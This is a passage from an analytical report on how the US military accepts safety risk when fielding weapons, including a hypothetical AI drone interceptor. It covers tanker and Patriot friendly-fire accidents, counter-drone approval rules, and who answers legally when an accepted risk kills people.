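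None of the four accidents involved an A-10. Planners can enforce the A-10 exclusion by never scheduling one with a KC-46, so nobody has to remember it in flight. The limits that failed were those people had to observe in the few seconds when something was going wrong. Fighter pilots had to allow for the stiff boom, and investigators found that the pilots in both 2022 accidents had not done so, according to Air Mobility Command's *KC-46A aircraft accident investigations released*. The F-22 pilot in the 2025 accident was a student with 13 hours in the aircraft.

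The tanker displays a warning when the force on the nozzle gets too high, but the warning was hard to see against the camera picture and lay outside the operator's direct field of view, according to Defense One's *Refueling accidents tied to troubled KC-46 boom, investigations find* (2025). After the October 2022 accident, the head of the investigation concluded that the operator could not reasonably have recognised his own mistaken input (Task & Purpose, *Air Force faults crew in second tanker accident that tore off boom*), so more training would not have helped him much.

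In November 2024 the command widened the refuelling envelope, the space between the two aircraft, from six feet to ten to give operators more time and a better view. The 2025 accident came eight months later. One accident in eight months, after three in about two years, is too little data to tell whether the wider envelope helped.

### Limits that suit AI

The KC-46 is a conventional aircraft, and public evidence about limits on fielded military AI is scarce. Still, the difference between a planner's limit and a crew's limit carries over, and software has an advantage here because it can enforce some limits itself. For the interceptor they might look like this:

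| Limit | What the software or launcher can enforce | What still depends on people |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted places | Refuse to arm outside stored boundaries | Drawing the boundaries correctly, and coping when jamming hides the launcher's position |
| Permitted targets | Refuse to launch at anything that sends a friendly code or exceeds a set size | Recognising a friendly aircraft that sends no code |
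| Permitted modes | Keep autonomous firing locked until a commander opens it | Deciding when an attack justifies opening it |
| Human confirmation | Hold the launch until a soldier presses a button | Looking at the aircraft before pressing it |
| Weather | Lock the launcher when a sensor measures poor visibility | Noticing conditions that no sensor measures |
| Monitoring | Record every label and raise an alarm at unusual input | Comparing the labels with what was really in the sky |
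| Expiry date | Drop to a restricted mode when the date passes | Renewing the permission on evidence and not out of habit |
| Re-approval after an update | Run only model versions with an approved digital signature | Deciding whether a new version deserves one |

A rule to fire only at drones gives less protection than it appears to, because the system relies on the classifier to identify them. If the classifier mislabels something else as a drone, the rule still allows the system to fire. A size limit measured by radar, or a code identifying friendly aircraft, adds protection because it does not rely on the same model.

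Human confirmation can fail the same way as the tanker's warning if the soldier has only the screen to rely on. The release should state what the soldier must be able to see, and testers should feed the crew false targets to find out how many they stop.

When the permission expires, the interceptor could fall back to soldier-approved launches, which would keep up the pressure to renew it without disarming the base. If the interceptor instead shut down during a drone attack, the crew would learn to defeat the lock.

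Re-approval of updates is the limit most likely to lapse in a long war. Jack Shanahan, the former head of the Pentagon's AI centre, doubts that every update can go back to a central test site during intense fighting. He suggests training people to test AI inside combat units and giving them a special patch, like those worn by graduates of the elite fighter schools, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. A qualified sergeant could run each update on a fixed set of recordings and at least catch one that no longer recognises helicopters. The sergeant should hold the signing key for updates so that a tired commander can't skip the test.

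Lifting a limit on AI should require better evidence than Air Mobility Command used. A boom operator knows when a contact goes badly, but a battery's crew may never learn that its classifier labelled a passing helicopter hostile while the launcher was off. The Army could use a restricted period to look for such errors by running the radar and classifier with the launcher locked. If 40 friendly helicopters flew past each day, the battery would record about 3,000 passes in 75 days. Many would be repeat flights by the same aircraft, but they would at least come from the right base in the right weather. Someone would have to check the labels against flight records, which would be tedious but much cheaper than hiring helicopters for a range.

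### The counter-drone memorandum

Hegseth has told officials to use this kind of qualified approval more often for weapons like the interceptor. His memorandum on counter-drone equipment bears the date 28 September 2026, and the department released it on 2 October. Drones had been appearing over American bases, and in January the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Immediate Attention Required to Protect DoD Covered Assets Against Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2026) had warned the Secretary about their protection. The memorandum's main rules on approvals, as Newsroom America's *Pentagon Orders Faster Counter-Drone Approvals to Defend US Airspace* (2026) summarises them, are these:

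- Officials must treat delay as an operational risk.
- They must use interim, conditional or time-bound approvals when testing supports "low or manageable risk".
- They must draw on earlier approvals, test data and safeguards when they decide comparable cases.
- The services may not repeat a weapons safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk.
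- An official who refuses a request must write down why and send the reasons to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, the Pentagon's counter-drone office.
- If an official does not act within 30 days, the requester notifies the Secretary's office.

Legal reviews should generally take no more than 10 days once the lawyers have the information they need. The department must also create a single process for granting authorities to operate, to cut the wait for tested systems from months to days or weeks.

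The safety standard has no risk level called "manageable." After sixty clean passes, the danger to friendly helicopters still counts as high under the standard. A program could argue that the identification lock and a remote site make the danger manageable, and it might be right. In that case, the approval should name the lock and the site as conditions, so that it no longer applies if the interceptor is moved somewhere like an airport.

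The rule on repeat reviews will save work, because a second base should not have to prove again that the rocket motor is safe to store. The task force will also keep "common hazard assessments" and approved safeguards for everyone to use, according to *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026). But a shared assessment can spread its mistakes. If the first one assumed that few helicopters fly nearby, every base that reuses it relies on that assumption. A contractor could also describe a retrained classifier as the same configuration with no new risk, although nobody can know that before testing it.

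The rules on refusals change the most. The safety standard requires a signature to accept a risk but none to decline it, so an official could keep the interceptor out of a base by not acting on the request. The memorandum now requires a written reason for a refusal, and if a request goes unanswered for 30 days, the requester reports the matter to the Secretary's office. The weapon still can't be released without approval, even after the 30 days have passed.

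Hegseth issued a corrected copy dated 5 November. Vincent, who saw the text, reported that it directs officials to record any delay or refusal as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force. The correction only removed references to a deputy general counsel for the new drone portfolio and a line saying that a fielding review would be coordinated with that lawyer's help. The Pentagon did not explain the change. The line may have been cut only because the references to the lawyer were, but officials rushing a program would have little reason to object to losing a mention of a fielding review.

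The memorandum does not change the rules for using counter-drone weapons, including section 130i of title 10, the law that lets the department act against drones threatening certain sites in the United States. A December 2025 policy already gave commanders in the United States wide discretion to defend their airspace, according to the Department of War's *C-UAS Policy in the U.S. Homeland*. The published accounts describe no change to who must sign for a high safety risk or which autonomous weapons need senior review.

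The memorandum also does not authorise compromises to the safety of the public or service members. The sensible reading is that existing safety rules still apply, since a literal reading would rule out most conditional approvals. Any interceptor with an open fault puts somebody at slightly more risk. *Agencies agree to counter unauthorized drones without compromising civilian safety* (Vincent, 2026) reports that federal agencies made a similar promise in an agreement they signed in November. Neither text defines how much risk counts as a compromise, so officials must decide that in hard cases.

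### Working out the two harms

The memorandum tells officials to count the harm from waiting. They could do so with a simple calculation, illustrated here with invented figures. Suppose the contractor needs 180 days to fix the classifier, and the Army must decide whether to field the interceptor now or wait.

If the Army fields it now, two unscheduled friendly aircraft a day will pass the base, or 360 before the fix. Let *p* be the share that the classifier mistakes for drones. The identification lock fails to stop 1 in 20 of the resulting launches, and four people die in each aircraft hit. The expected number of deaths is 360 × *p* × 0.05 × 4, or 72*p*.

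If the Army waits, 20 hostile drones that the interceptor would have stopped will get through. Each kills 0.1 people on average, so waiting leads to 2 expected deaths.

The two harms are equal when *p* is 2.8 per cent. Sixty clean passes are consistent with any error rate up to 4.9 per cent, so they don't show whether the Army should field the interceptor or wait. If the true rate is 1 per cent, fielding it loses 0.7 lives and saves 2, so the Army should go ahead. If the rate is 4.9 per cent, fielding it loses 3.5 lives and the Army should wait.

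The answer depends on the base as well.

| Base | Drones the interceptor would have stopped | Expected deaths from waiting | Error rate at which the harms are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 1 | 0.1 | 0.14% |
| Attacked now and then | 20 | 2 | 2.8% |
| Attacked every night | 100 | 10 | 13.9% |

Sixty clean passes are enough to justify fielding at the base under nightly attack, because they make an error rate as high as 13.9 per cent very unlikely. The quiet base would need more than 2,100, so approving the system for every base after sixty would be wrong for the quiet one.

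At the middle base, about four hours of further testing could settle the matter. That is enough time for 47 more passes, at one every five minutes. If the classifier got them all right, for a total of 107, testers could rule out an error rate above 2.8 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. It might not, since even a classifier with a true error rate of 1 per cent has a 38 per cent chance of making at least one mistake in 47 passes. But the chance of an answer is good enough to justify an afternoon of flying.

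The length of the wait does not affect the choice. If the fix takes 360 days, both harms double and the break-even error rate stays at 2.8 per cent. A fix being nearly ready is therefore a reason to worry less about either decision, but not by itself a reason to wait. A delay to the fix still matters to the official who accepted the risk, because someone who accepted six months of it may not have been willing to accept years. The tanker, for example, will have been cleared for worldwide use with its old cameras for more than five years by the time the new ones start to arrive in 2028.

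Fielding the interceptor with limits can be better than either fielding it without them or waiting. Suppose that requiring a soldier to identify each target by eye before launch prevents 90 per cent of the remaining accidents but lets through 30 per cent of the drones that the interceptor would otherwise have stopped. The expected deaths are now 7.2*p* + 0.6. Even at an error rate of 4.9 per cent, that is about 0.95, less than half the deaths expected from waiting. The Army should therefore field the interceptor with this limit if the true error rate is anywhere in the range the tests left open.

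But that result depends on how many mistakes the soldier catches. If the crew gets used to pressing the button and catches only half of them, the deaths at 4.9 per cent rise to about 2.4, and waiting is better again. An official who signs a conditional release because of a human check needs to know how well the check works, and should ask for a test of the crew before another thousand passes by the classifier.

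### Who bears each harm

A total count of deaths doesn't show who dies. Waiting endangers the soldiers on the base, while fielding the interceptor endangers helicopter crews, their passengers and people living where wreckage could fall. An official who fields it and saves two soldiers at the cost of one pilot has reduced the total number of deaths, but has also put the risk on a squadron that never asked for the interceptor.

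Some of the mathematics has the same problem. Werner describes a proposed "safety score" for classifiers that puts a weight on each possible outcome, such as a missed threat or a false alarm. A contractor who gives a false alarm a tenth of the weight of a missed drone is making a decision about helicopter crews that a commander should make.

Under the existing procedure, the users' representative must concur with a serious or high risk, but represents only the air-defence units that will operate the interceptor. The procedure doesn't require concurrence from the aviation units that fly past it. The Army should ask for their concurrence wherever friendly aircraft bear most of the risk, and for that of the civil aviation authorities where the aircraft are airliners.

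### For and against counting delay

The best reason to count delay as a risk is that people die from it and officials seldom have to answer for those deaths. If a fielded interceptor hits a helicopter, investigators will find the name of the person who accepted the risk. But if a drone hits a barracks that had no interceptor, they will probably blame the enemy and give little attention to the official who held up the request for five months. Careful officials will therefore refuse too often, even if they mean well. Requiring written reasons for a refusal helps to correct this, and it lets the program learn what to fix, which it can't do when a request goes unanswered.

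The KC-46 supports this argument. Its early clearances let it take over missions from older tankers that were already busy, and the accidents that followed were expensive but killed no one. If the Air Force had waited for the new cameras, the KC-46 still would not be flying those missions.

The most serious objection is that the harm from delay is easier to document than the danger to helicopters. The delay is a known 30 days, and the unit that wants the interceptor estimates how many drones will come, with no reason to guess low. The test may be too small to reveal the danger to helicopters. After sixty clean passes, an official cannot prove that the risk is unacceptable, only that nobody has shown it to be acceptable, which is an awkward reason to give for a refusal.

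The refusal also goes to an office whose job is to get counter-drone equipment into use. Its spokesman told Vincent that it "will not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat". An official who expects this office to read the refusal may decide that approving is easier. The DoW Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Military Services' Implementation of Joint Interagency Task Force 401* (2026) is examining how closely the services follow the office's guidance on testing, buying and using this equipment. If the services follow the guidance fully, the evaluation could be favorable even if the guidance leads to too many weak approvals.

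Shanahan saw the same pressure building in AI generally. He warned that if the services rush out systems for fear of losing to China, they will discover on the battlefield that some do not work as intended. Hegseth had favoured speed in his January AI strategy. The counter-drone memorandum is more careful because it at least ties conditional approvals to test results.

It is right to count delay as a risk, but the memorandum makes officials justify only one of the two decisions in this way. Approvals and refusals should use the same form, which would estimate the harm from waiting and the harm from failures before the fix, and give the test results behind each estimate. "Not enough evidence" should be an acceptable reason for refusing if the official also states what evidence would be enough. At the middle base that would be 47 more clean passes, which the testers could fly long before the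 30 days ended.

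## Who answers when an accepted risk causes harm

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. Army tests had already shown that the Patriot's software could misclassify objects its radar detected. The shootings are a real example of the interceptor's worst case, in which a weapon with a known fault kills a friendly crew. Investigators examined the crews, the software, the training and the rules, but no public record shows that anyone who approved the Patriot with that fault was held accountable.

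### What tests had shown about the Patriot

In the Patriot's semi-automatic mode, a soldier must authorise each launch. In automatic mode, the computer launches unless a soldier stops it. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who has worked on air defence for more than 35 years, writes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that the automatic mode came from Safeguard, an earlier system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. When the Army first issued the Patriot in 1984, it told units not to use automatic mode. The Army came to rely on that mode after the 1991 Gulf War, when Patriots used it against Iraqi Scud missiles, which arrive too fast for a person to manage each step.

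The Gulf War also provides an early example of deaths from a known software fault. A timing error grew as a Patriot battery's computer ran for many hours, and the battery failed to stop a Scud that killed 28 soldiers in a barracks at Dhahran. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) recounts that technical specialists knew about the error and had already written a patch, but gave it low priority because they doubted that any crew would run the computer for so long without restarting it.

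*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that several operational tests found that Patriot's automatic software misclassified targets. Later upgrades did not fully fix the problem, and the Army left it out of crew training and tactical procedures. In practice, the Army accepted the risk because it assumed that crews would compensate for the errors, but nobody had tested whether they could. Crews learned instead to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

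The electronic safeguard was also weak. Military aircraft carry a transponder that answers a radio challenge with a code identifying them as friendly. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Secretary of Defense, found that the encrypted version of this system had performed very poorly in Iraq, as it had in many training exercises. The panel was "puzzled" that the problem had never attracted enough support for a proper fix.

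### The Tornado and the Hornet

The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait. As it descended, its flight path matched the Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery's crew believed a missile was coming straight at them and fired in self-defence. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the criteria were far too broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide, not just those that Iraq might have.

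The Tornado's transponder did not respond, probably because its power supply had failed without setting off a warning in the cockpit. The battery could not use a simpler, unencrypted code because nobody had loaded it, and some of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The British inquiry found that the battery's crew had about a minute to decide, and that the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado if they had waited. Hawley puts the time at less than ten seconds.

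As a new safeguard, commanders then put the launchers on standby but left the batteries in automatic mode, so that somebody could check again before anything fired. On 2 April radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. Hawley writes that the tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare. Because the software was in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. While searching for the nonexistent target, the missile found a Navy F/A-18 Hornet.

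Central Command, which ran the war, described the order differently. It said in its summary that two batteries and the command centre had all mistaken the jet for a missile, that their agreement had made them more confident, and that the centre had ordered the launch, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). Hawley explains how an order to get ready could have the effect of an order to fire. On either account, the extra human check did not work as its designers intended.

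The Patriots' error rate depends on what it is measured against. They shot down two friendly aircraft while the coalition flew about 41,000 sorties, or one for every 20,500. Under the current safety standard, that probability would count as remote, and an official at the level of program executive officer could accept the risk. The Defense Science Board thought that Patriots could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If there were 3 million observations, the rate falls to one in 1.5 million, and a program manager could accept the risk. But only nine enemy missiles needed intercepting in the campaign, so the two mistakes made up 18 per cent of the American Patriots' 11 engagements.

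### Whom the inquiries blamed

The Royal Air Force's board of inquiry identified eight contributory factors in the loss of the Tornado, including the classification criteria, the crew's training, the rules of engagement and the faulty transponder. It found that the Patriot crew had followed the rules. Different organisations were responsible for these factors, so each could blame the others. At the 2006 inquests, the coroner gave narrative verdicts, which describe how people died without assigning legal liability, and called the navigator's death "entirely avoidable", according to BBC News' *RAF Iraq deaths were 'avoidable'* (2006).

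In the Hornet case, the Army's board recommended that the tactical director receive a reprimand from a general for not stopping the missile after launch. Hawley thought this was unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. Central Command eventually decided that no discipline was warranted. The pilot's father, a former combat pilot, said he did not hold the soldiers responsible.

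The Army added oversight to launch decisions and taught crews to question the software. But when it tested a major upgrade in 2006, friendly-fire incidents were still "all-too-frequent", Hawley reports. The request for a conditional release of that upgrade mostly left out the human errors and poor training that the test had exposed. An official who signed after reading only the request would not have known what risk they were accepting. The people who wrote the request would deserve at least as much blame as that official.

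In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea. The ship's crew did not clearly understand which of its identification functions were working, and reports of faults had not moved up the chain of command, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*.

### What each route must prove

Suppose the interceptor hits a friendly helicopter and kills its crew after an official accepted a high risk of such an accident. The families and the Army could seek accountability through several processes, each with its own standard.

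| Route | What it must establish | Whom it can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Safety investigation | What caused the accident and how to prevent another | Nobody, because it cannot punish |
| Command investigation | What happened and who fell short | Anyone under the command, through recommendations |
| Dereliction of duty | A duty the person knew or should have known about, and a wilful or negligent failure to do it | Service members, but rarely civilian officials |
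| Command responsibility | A war crime by subordinates that the commander knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish | Commanders and some civilian superiors |
| State responsibility | A breach of international law by the state's forces | The state |
| Civil suit | Negligence or a defective product, and an exception to government immunity | The government or the supplier |

Safety investigators promise witnesses confidentiality so that they will admit mistakes, and the services may not use those statements to discipline anyone. The investigators who learn most about an accident therefore cannot hold anyone responsible for it. A separate command investigation has to collect its own evidence, and command investigators tend to start with the people nearest to the accident. Ding found that the Pentagon's report on the USS Vincennes, the cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner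 in 1988, refers to the ship's captain more than 70 times but never mentions RCA, which developed the ship's Aegis combat system.

A charge of dereliction works best against a person who ignored a clear instruction. In 2002 an American F-16 pilot, Harry Schmidt, bombed Canadian soldiers in Afghanistan and killed four of them. Controllers had warned him to make sure his target was not friendly. Schmidt did not face a court-martial. He first faced charges of manslaughter and aggravated assault, but the Air Force reduced them to dereliction of duty, and the case ended in a reprimand, according to NBC News' *U.S. pilot reprimanded in ‘friendly fire’ case*.

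The official who accepted the interceptor's risk would be much harder to charge. The official's duty was to examine the evidence, obtain the users' concurrence and decide, and the signature is evidence that the official did so. A prosecutor would need to show something more, such as that the official concealed test results or signed without reading the file. Military law also rarely applies to civilians, and the component acquisition executive, who signs for high risks, is normally a civilian. The executive's superiors could dismiss him or her but are not required to.

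A mistake that kills civilians may lead to no punishment. On 29 August 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed an aid worker, Zemerai Ahmadi, and nine members of his family, including seven children. OPB's *No troops disciplined in US strike killing Afghan civilians* (2021) reports that an Air Force general who reviewed the strike found no misconduct or negligence, and that Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin accepted two commanders' advice not to discipline anyone.

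Command responsibility would not apply to the interceptor, because accidentally hitting a friendly helicopter is not a war crime. It could apply if soldiers used the hunter, the autonomous weapon described earlier, to kill villagers deliberately and their commander let them. The software cannot be the guilty subordinate because it cannot form criminal intent. A commander who sent the hunter into a crowded town knowing that it could not tell soldiers from farmers might instead be directly guilty of an indiscriminate attack, but a prosecutor would have to prove what the commander knew. Test results that reached the commander would help prove it, which gives a careless commander a reason not to ask for them.

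Under the law of state responsibility, a country answers for what its armed forces do, regardless of who approved the weapon. But the country must have breached international law, and an honest mistake may not be a breach if the attackers took reasonable precautions. Enforcement is also difficult because an international court usually needs both countries' consent to hear a case. After the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, Iran brought a case to the International Court of Justice. The countries settled in 1996, and the United States paid $61.8 million for the Iranian victims' families without admitting legal liability.

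### Why service members cannot sue

The helicopter crew's families would probably want to sue the Army for negligence, but the Feres doctrine would stop them. It comes from *Feres v. United States*, a 1950 Supreme Court decision about a soldier, Rudolph Feres, who died in a barracks fire. The plaintiff claimed that the Army knew, or should have known, that the building's defective heating plant made it unsafe. The Court held that the law allowing negligence suits against the government does not cover service members' injuries that are "incident to service".

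The Court relied partly on the fact that service members already receive benefits for death and injury without having to prove fault. Later decisions added that lawsuits would require judges to second-guess military orders. That second reason makes sense for a sergeant's order under fire, but it is much weaker for a decision that an official made years earlier with the test report available. In 2019 Congress allowed claims for medical malpractice in the military, but not for defective weapons.

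The Feres doctrine does not bar suits by civilians, but they face other obstacles. The law on negligence suits excludes claims that arise in foreign countries or from combat in wartime. It also protects "discretionary functions", meaning decisions in which officials weigh policy considerations such as safety, cost and military need. If wreckage from the interceptor fell on a house in Texas, the government would argue that accepting the risk was such a decision.

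In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), the Supreme Court held that this exception does not apply when an official disobeys a specific mandatory rule. If the program manager signed for a high risk that only the component acquisition executive could accept, the family in Texas would therefore have a better case against the government.

### What a supplier gains by disclosing a danger

The families could try suing the interceptor's manufacturer instead. Its main protection would be the government contractor defence, which the Supreme Court set out in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). David Boyle, a Marine helicopter copilot, survived a crash off Virginia but drowned because he could not get out. His father argued that the escape hatch was badly designed because it opened outwards, against the pressure of the water. A jury awarded him $725,000, but the Supreme Court held that a supplier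 is not liable for a design defect in military equipment if it can show three things:

- The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
- The equipment conformed to them.
- The supplier warned the government about any dangers that it knew of and the government did not.

The reasoning is that the government has a right to choose a design that trades some safety for military performance. If suppliers had to pay for those choices, they would charge the government more or refuse the work. The duty to warn stops suppliers from profiting by hiding what they know.

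Suppose the interceptor's manufacturer finds that the classifier often mistakes a helicopter seen head-on for a large drone. It reports this in writing, but the Army approves the design and the component acquisition executive accepts the risk. If the classifier then makes that mistake, the manufacturer has a strong defence because it disclosed the fault and the Army chose to accept it. Responsibility has shifted to the executive. But Feres bars the families from suing the Army, and federal law protects the executive from personal liability for negligence on the job, so no court will examine whether the decision was reasonable.

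Four justices dissented in *Boyle*. Justice William Brennan pointed out that the family could have sued if the company had designed the same helicopter for a commercial buyer. His objection is strongest when the government merely accepted what the supplier offered, and the majority partly recognised this. Writing for the majority, Justice Antonin Scalia gave the example of an official who orders stock helicopters by model number. He reasoned that the government has no real interest in how their hatches open, so the defence should not apply to the hatches.

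That example matters for AI because the Pentagon increasingly wants to buy commercial products. A general-purpose model that the Army orders from a catalogue looks more like the stock helicopter than a purpose-built one. Even with the interceptor, the Army might specify that the classifier must find 95 per cent of hostile drones but let the manufacturer choose the training data. If the classifier failed because the data contained almost no snow, a court could decide that the government had never approved the feature that caused the accident.

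The duty to warn also has a gap, because courts have generally read it as covering dangers the supplier actually knows about, not those it should have discovered. A manufacturer that never tests its classifier in snow has nothing to disclose about how it performs there. The Army can close this gap with a contract that requires specific tests and disclosure of every result. It should also keep the results, because undocumented shortfalls, which GAO warned about, would leave a court unsure who knew about them.

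A supplier may not need the *Boyle* defence for harm caused in combat. Families of people killed by the Vincennes sued the government and several companies involved in building Aegis. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court ruled that the exclusion for combat protected the government and that the companies should have similar protection. A manufacturer may therefore face more legal risk if an interceptor fails in training than if it fails in war.

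### Open risks on the Osprey

The V-22 Osprey, a military aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane, shows what can happen after officials record a risk. The case does not involve AI, but the aircraft's known dangers are unusually well documented. Twenty service members have died in four Osprey crashes since 2022, and on 12 December 2025 the Navy and GAO each published a review of the aircraft.

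*Osprey Aircraft*, testimony by a GAO director (Moldafsky, 2026), reports that the Osprey program office had identified 79 safety risks since 2010. By June 2025 it had closed 45 and left 34 open or under observation. Six of the 34 were general hazards of military flying, such as bird strikes, which the program had accepted for its whole life. The other 28 had a median age of about nine years, and 17 had been unresolved for six to 14 years. Eight serious risks had been open for a median of ten years, according to Marine Corps Times (2025).

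Nineteen of these risks were "open" rather than formally accepted, meaning that the program had identified them but had not finished analysing or responding to them. Crews were flying with the danger either way, so a risk that stays open for years should raise the question of who signed for it.

The Navy's reviewers counted 12 Class A accidents, the most serious category, involving the V-22 Osprey in four years. Seven involved failures of parts that the program had already identified as dangerous, and in five of the 12 a known risk led to a catastrophic outcome (Defense One, *New GAO, Navy reports warn of serious V-22 Osprey safety risks*, 2025). The program's managers had identified the right dangers but failed to fix them in time.

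One such danger was a clutch that could slip and suddenly re-engage, sending a violent surge through the drive system. The program first saw this in 2010 and rated it serious. It redesigned the clutch and changed the procedures, but did not fully understand the fault and put no effective limit on it until 2023, according to The Air Current. In June 2022, the fault caused a crash in California that killed five Marines. Amber Sax, whose husband was one of them, said the failure to assess these risks properly "cost my husband his life". Under Feres, she cannot sue the Marine Corps for that failure.

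Another danger was flawed metal in the gearbox. When an Osprey crashed off Japan in November 2023 and killed eight airmen, investigators found that the program office had not told units about its earlier assessments of gearbox risk. Crews who don't know about a risk cannot respond to it by flying more cautiously or landing sooner when a warning light comes on. Better metal should cut the risk by an estimated 85 per cent, but the remaining risk will still be rated as serious. The Navy aims to finish replacing the gears by 2033 and the clutch assemblies by 2034, according to the Southern Maryland Chronicle (2025).

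Risks that are accepted separately also add up. The Navy's review listed 12 unresolved risks that could each cause a catastrophe at least once in a million flight hours. At that rate, the 12 together would cause at least 12 catastrophes per million hours, or about one every 83,000 hours. The services had 429 Ospreys in June 2025. If each flew 200 hours a year, they would have about one catastrophe a year from these causes alone. An official who signed for one of the 12 could reasonably think it tolerable without seeing the total. The interceptor could have the same problem if separate officials accepted its errors with helicopters, in snow and under jamming.

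GAO found that nobody was responsible for regularly checking whether the Osprey program was resolving its known risks. Reviews in 2001, 2009 and 2017 had also produced plans with no way to track whether anyone carried them out. The Navy says that the Osprey remains airworthy under its current controls, and it has accepted 32 recommendations for improvement. The department agreed with all five of GAO's recommendations, but all five were still open in July 2026, according to GAO's *Osprey Aircraft* (2025). When a risk acceptance has no expiry date, each new manager can inherit the risk without deciding whether it is still worth taking.

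### The school in Minab

The most serious 2026 case that may involve AI is the American strike on the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February. Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* puts the death toll between 157 and 168. Airwars identified 123 children among the dead, all aged 13 or younger. The school shared a block with buildings that Iran's Revolutionary Guard navy used, according to Just Security.

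The military's investigation had reached preliminary findings by March, but the Pentagon had not published any when the Associated Press reconstructed the strike months later. Most public information comes from unnamed officials, and the claims vary in strength.

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| An American missile hit the school | Preliminary military finding, reported through unnamed officials |
| Outdated targeting data may have led to the strike | The same preliminary investigation |
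| Officials ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence | Allegation by three unnamed sources |
| AI selected the school as a target | No published finding |

The first two claims come from The New York Times (2026). The Washington Post (2026) confirmed with its own sources that the initial investigation pointed to American responsibility. The allegation about ignored warnings comes from CNN, as reported in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). CNN's sources said the Pentagon's targeting software displayed alerts about the age of the intelligence, and that officials bypassed the checks for "expediency".

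Adm. Brad Cooper said that American forces used AI tools to help pick targets in the campaign and that people approved the strike, according to an automated summary by Particle News. His statement does not show that AI caused this mistake. If a database wrongly listed the school as a military building, a person working from it could have made the same error. AI might still have contributed by producing targets faster than people could check them, but no published evidence settles whether it did.

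If CNN's sources are right, somebody accepted a risk at Minab without calling it that. Skipping a check on old intelligence has the same effect as fielding the interceptor without testing it in snow. The targeting software's logs might show who dismissed the alerts and what they saw. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that the use of outdated data shows a failure to take all feasible precautions, which would matter for the United States' responsibility as a state. Convicting an individual of a war crime would generally require proof that the person was more than careless. The families would also struggle to sue in an American court because the deaths happened abroad and in combat.

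Commentators in New Lines Magazine and elsewhere also raised the dangers of AI after a friendly-fire shooting in Kuwait in 2026, but no inquiry has published a finding that AI caused the shooting.

### Whether autonomous weapons leave nobody responsible

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in "Killer Robots" (2007) that nobody could fairly be held responsible for deaths caused by truly autonomous weapons. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. Its programmers may have warned the buyers that it could choose the wrong target, and they could not predict everything it would learn. The commander who sent it did not choose the target. Punishing the machine would be meaningless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow concluded that using such a weapon is wrong, because a just war requires that somebody can fairly answer for the deaths.

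The obvious reply is that somebody formally accepted the risk. An official who fields the interceptor knowing that it misidentifies one helicopter in 1,000 cannot predict which helicopter it will hit, but knows what kind of accident to expect and roughly how often. We already hold an officer who orders an artillery barrage near a village responsible for that decision, even though nobody can predict where each shell will land.

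Sparrow thought the comparison with artillery weakened as machines made more of their own choices. The disagreement is about whether responsibility requires control over the particular act or only a fair understanding of the risk. For most military AI, understanding the risk should be enough. This is harder to argue when a weapon does something that no test suggested was possible. Even then, an official who knew the testing had large gaps is responsible for fielding the weapon anyway, though perhaps less so than one who ignored a measured fault.

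The Patriot shootings do not fit Sparrow's argument well. Testers had found the misclassification, and in 1992 Hawley had written a paper warning about automated air defence. A member of the Army's investigating team later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened. The shootings were foreseeable, but designers, testers, trainers and commanders shared responsibility for preventing them. A simpler weapon could have produced the same result if as many offices had shared the decisions.

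The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worries more that the wrong person will be blamed than that no one will. In "Moral Crumple Zones" (2019), she argues that people tend to blame the human operator nearest to an accident, even when that person had little control over an automated system. She compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, because the operator takes the blame and so protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

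The 2017 collision between the destroyer USS John S. McCain and an oil tanker, which killed ten sailors, fits her argument best. Ding writes that the ship's touch-screen steering system made errors more likely, but the Navy dismissed the ship's top officers and held none of the software's developers accountable. The officers bore some blame, since the captain had switched the system to a backup mode that removed safeguards. But the people who supplied the system kept their jobs, even though it was confusing and poorly documented.

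The Patriot's tactical director was nearly blamed too, but Central Command punished nobody, and the Pentagon punished nobody after the Kabul strike. Investigators in these cases spread the blame so widely that nobody was held responsible, more than they shifted it to the operator. Lavender could lead to either result, because the officers who spent 20 seconds on each name were the last people who could have caught a mistake but had little chance of doing so.

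The Osprey is the strongest evidence that having an official sign for a risk does not solve the problem. Its managers had a database of known risks, with grades and dates, yet crews died from dangers that had been listed there for years. Investigators can use a signature to identify whom to question, but it does not oblige anyone to question that official, who may have retired by the time of the accident.

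The interceptor's risk acceptance should therefore expire after a year, or sooner if the model changes. The official then in office would have to read the accident and near-miss reports, renew the acceptance or withdraw the weapon, and tell the battery and the helicopter squadrons which faults remain. If the interceptor later hit a helicopter, the official who answered for it would have recently chosen to keep running the risk.

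## Britain's system of naming the responsible person in advance

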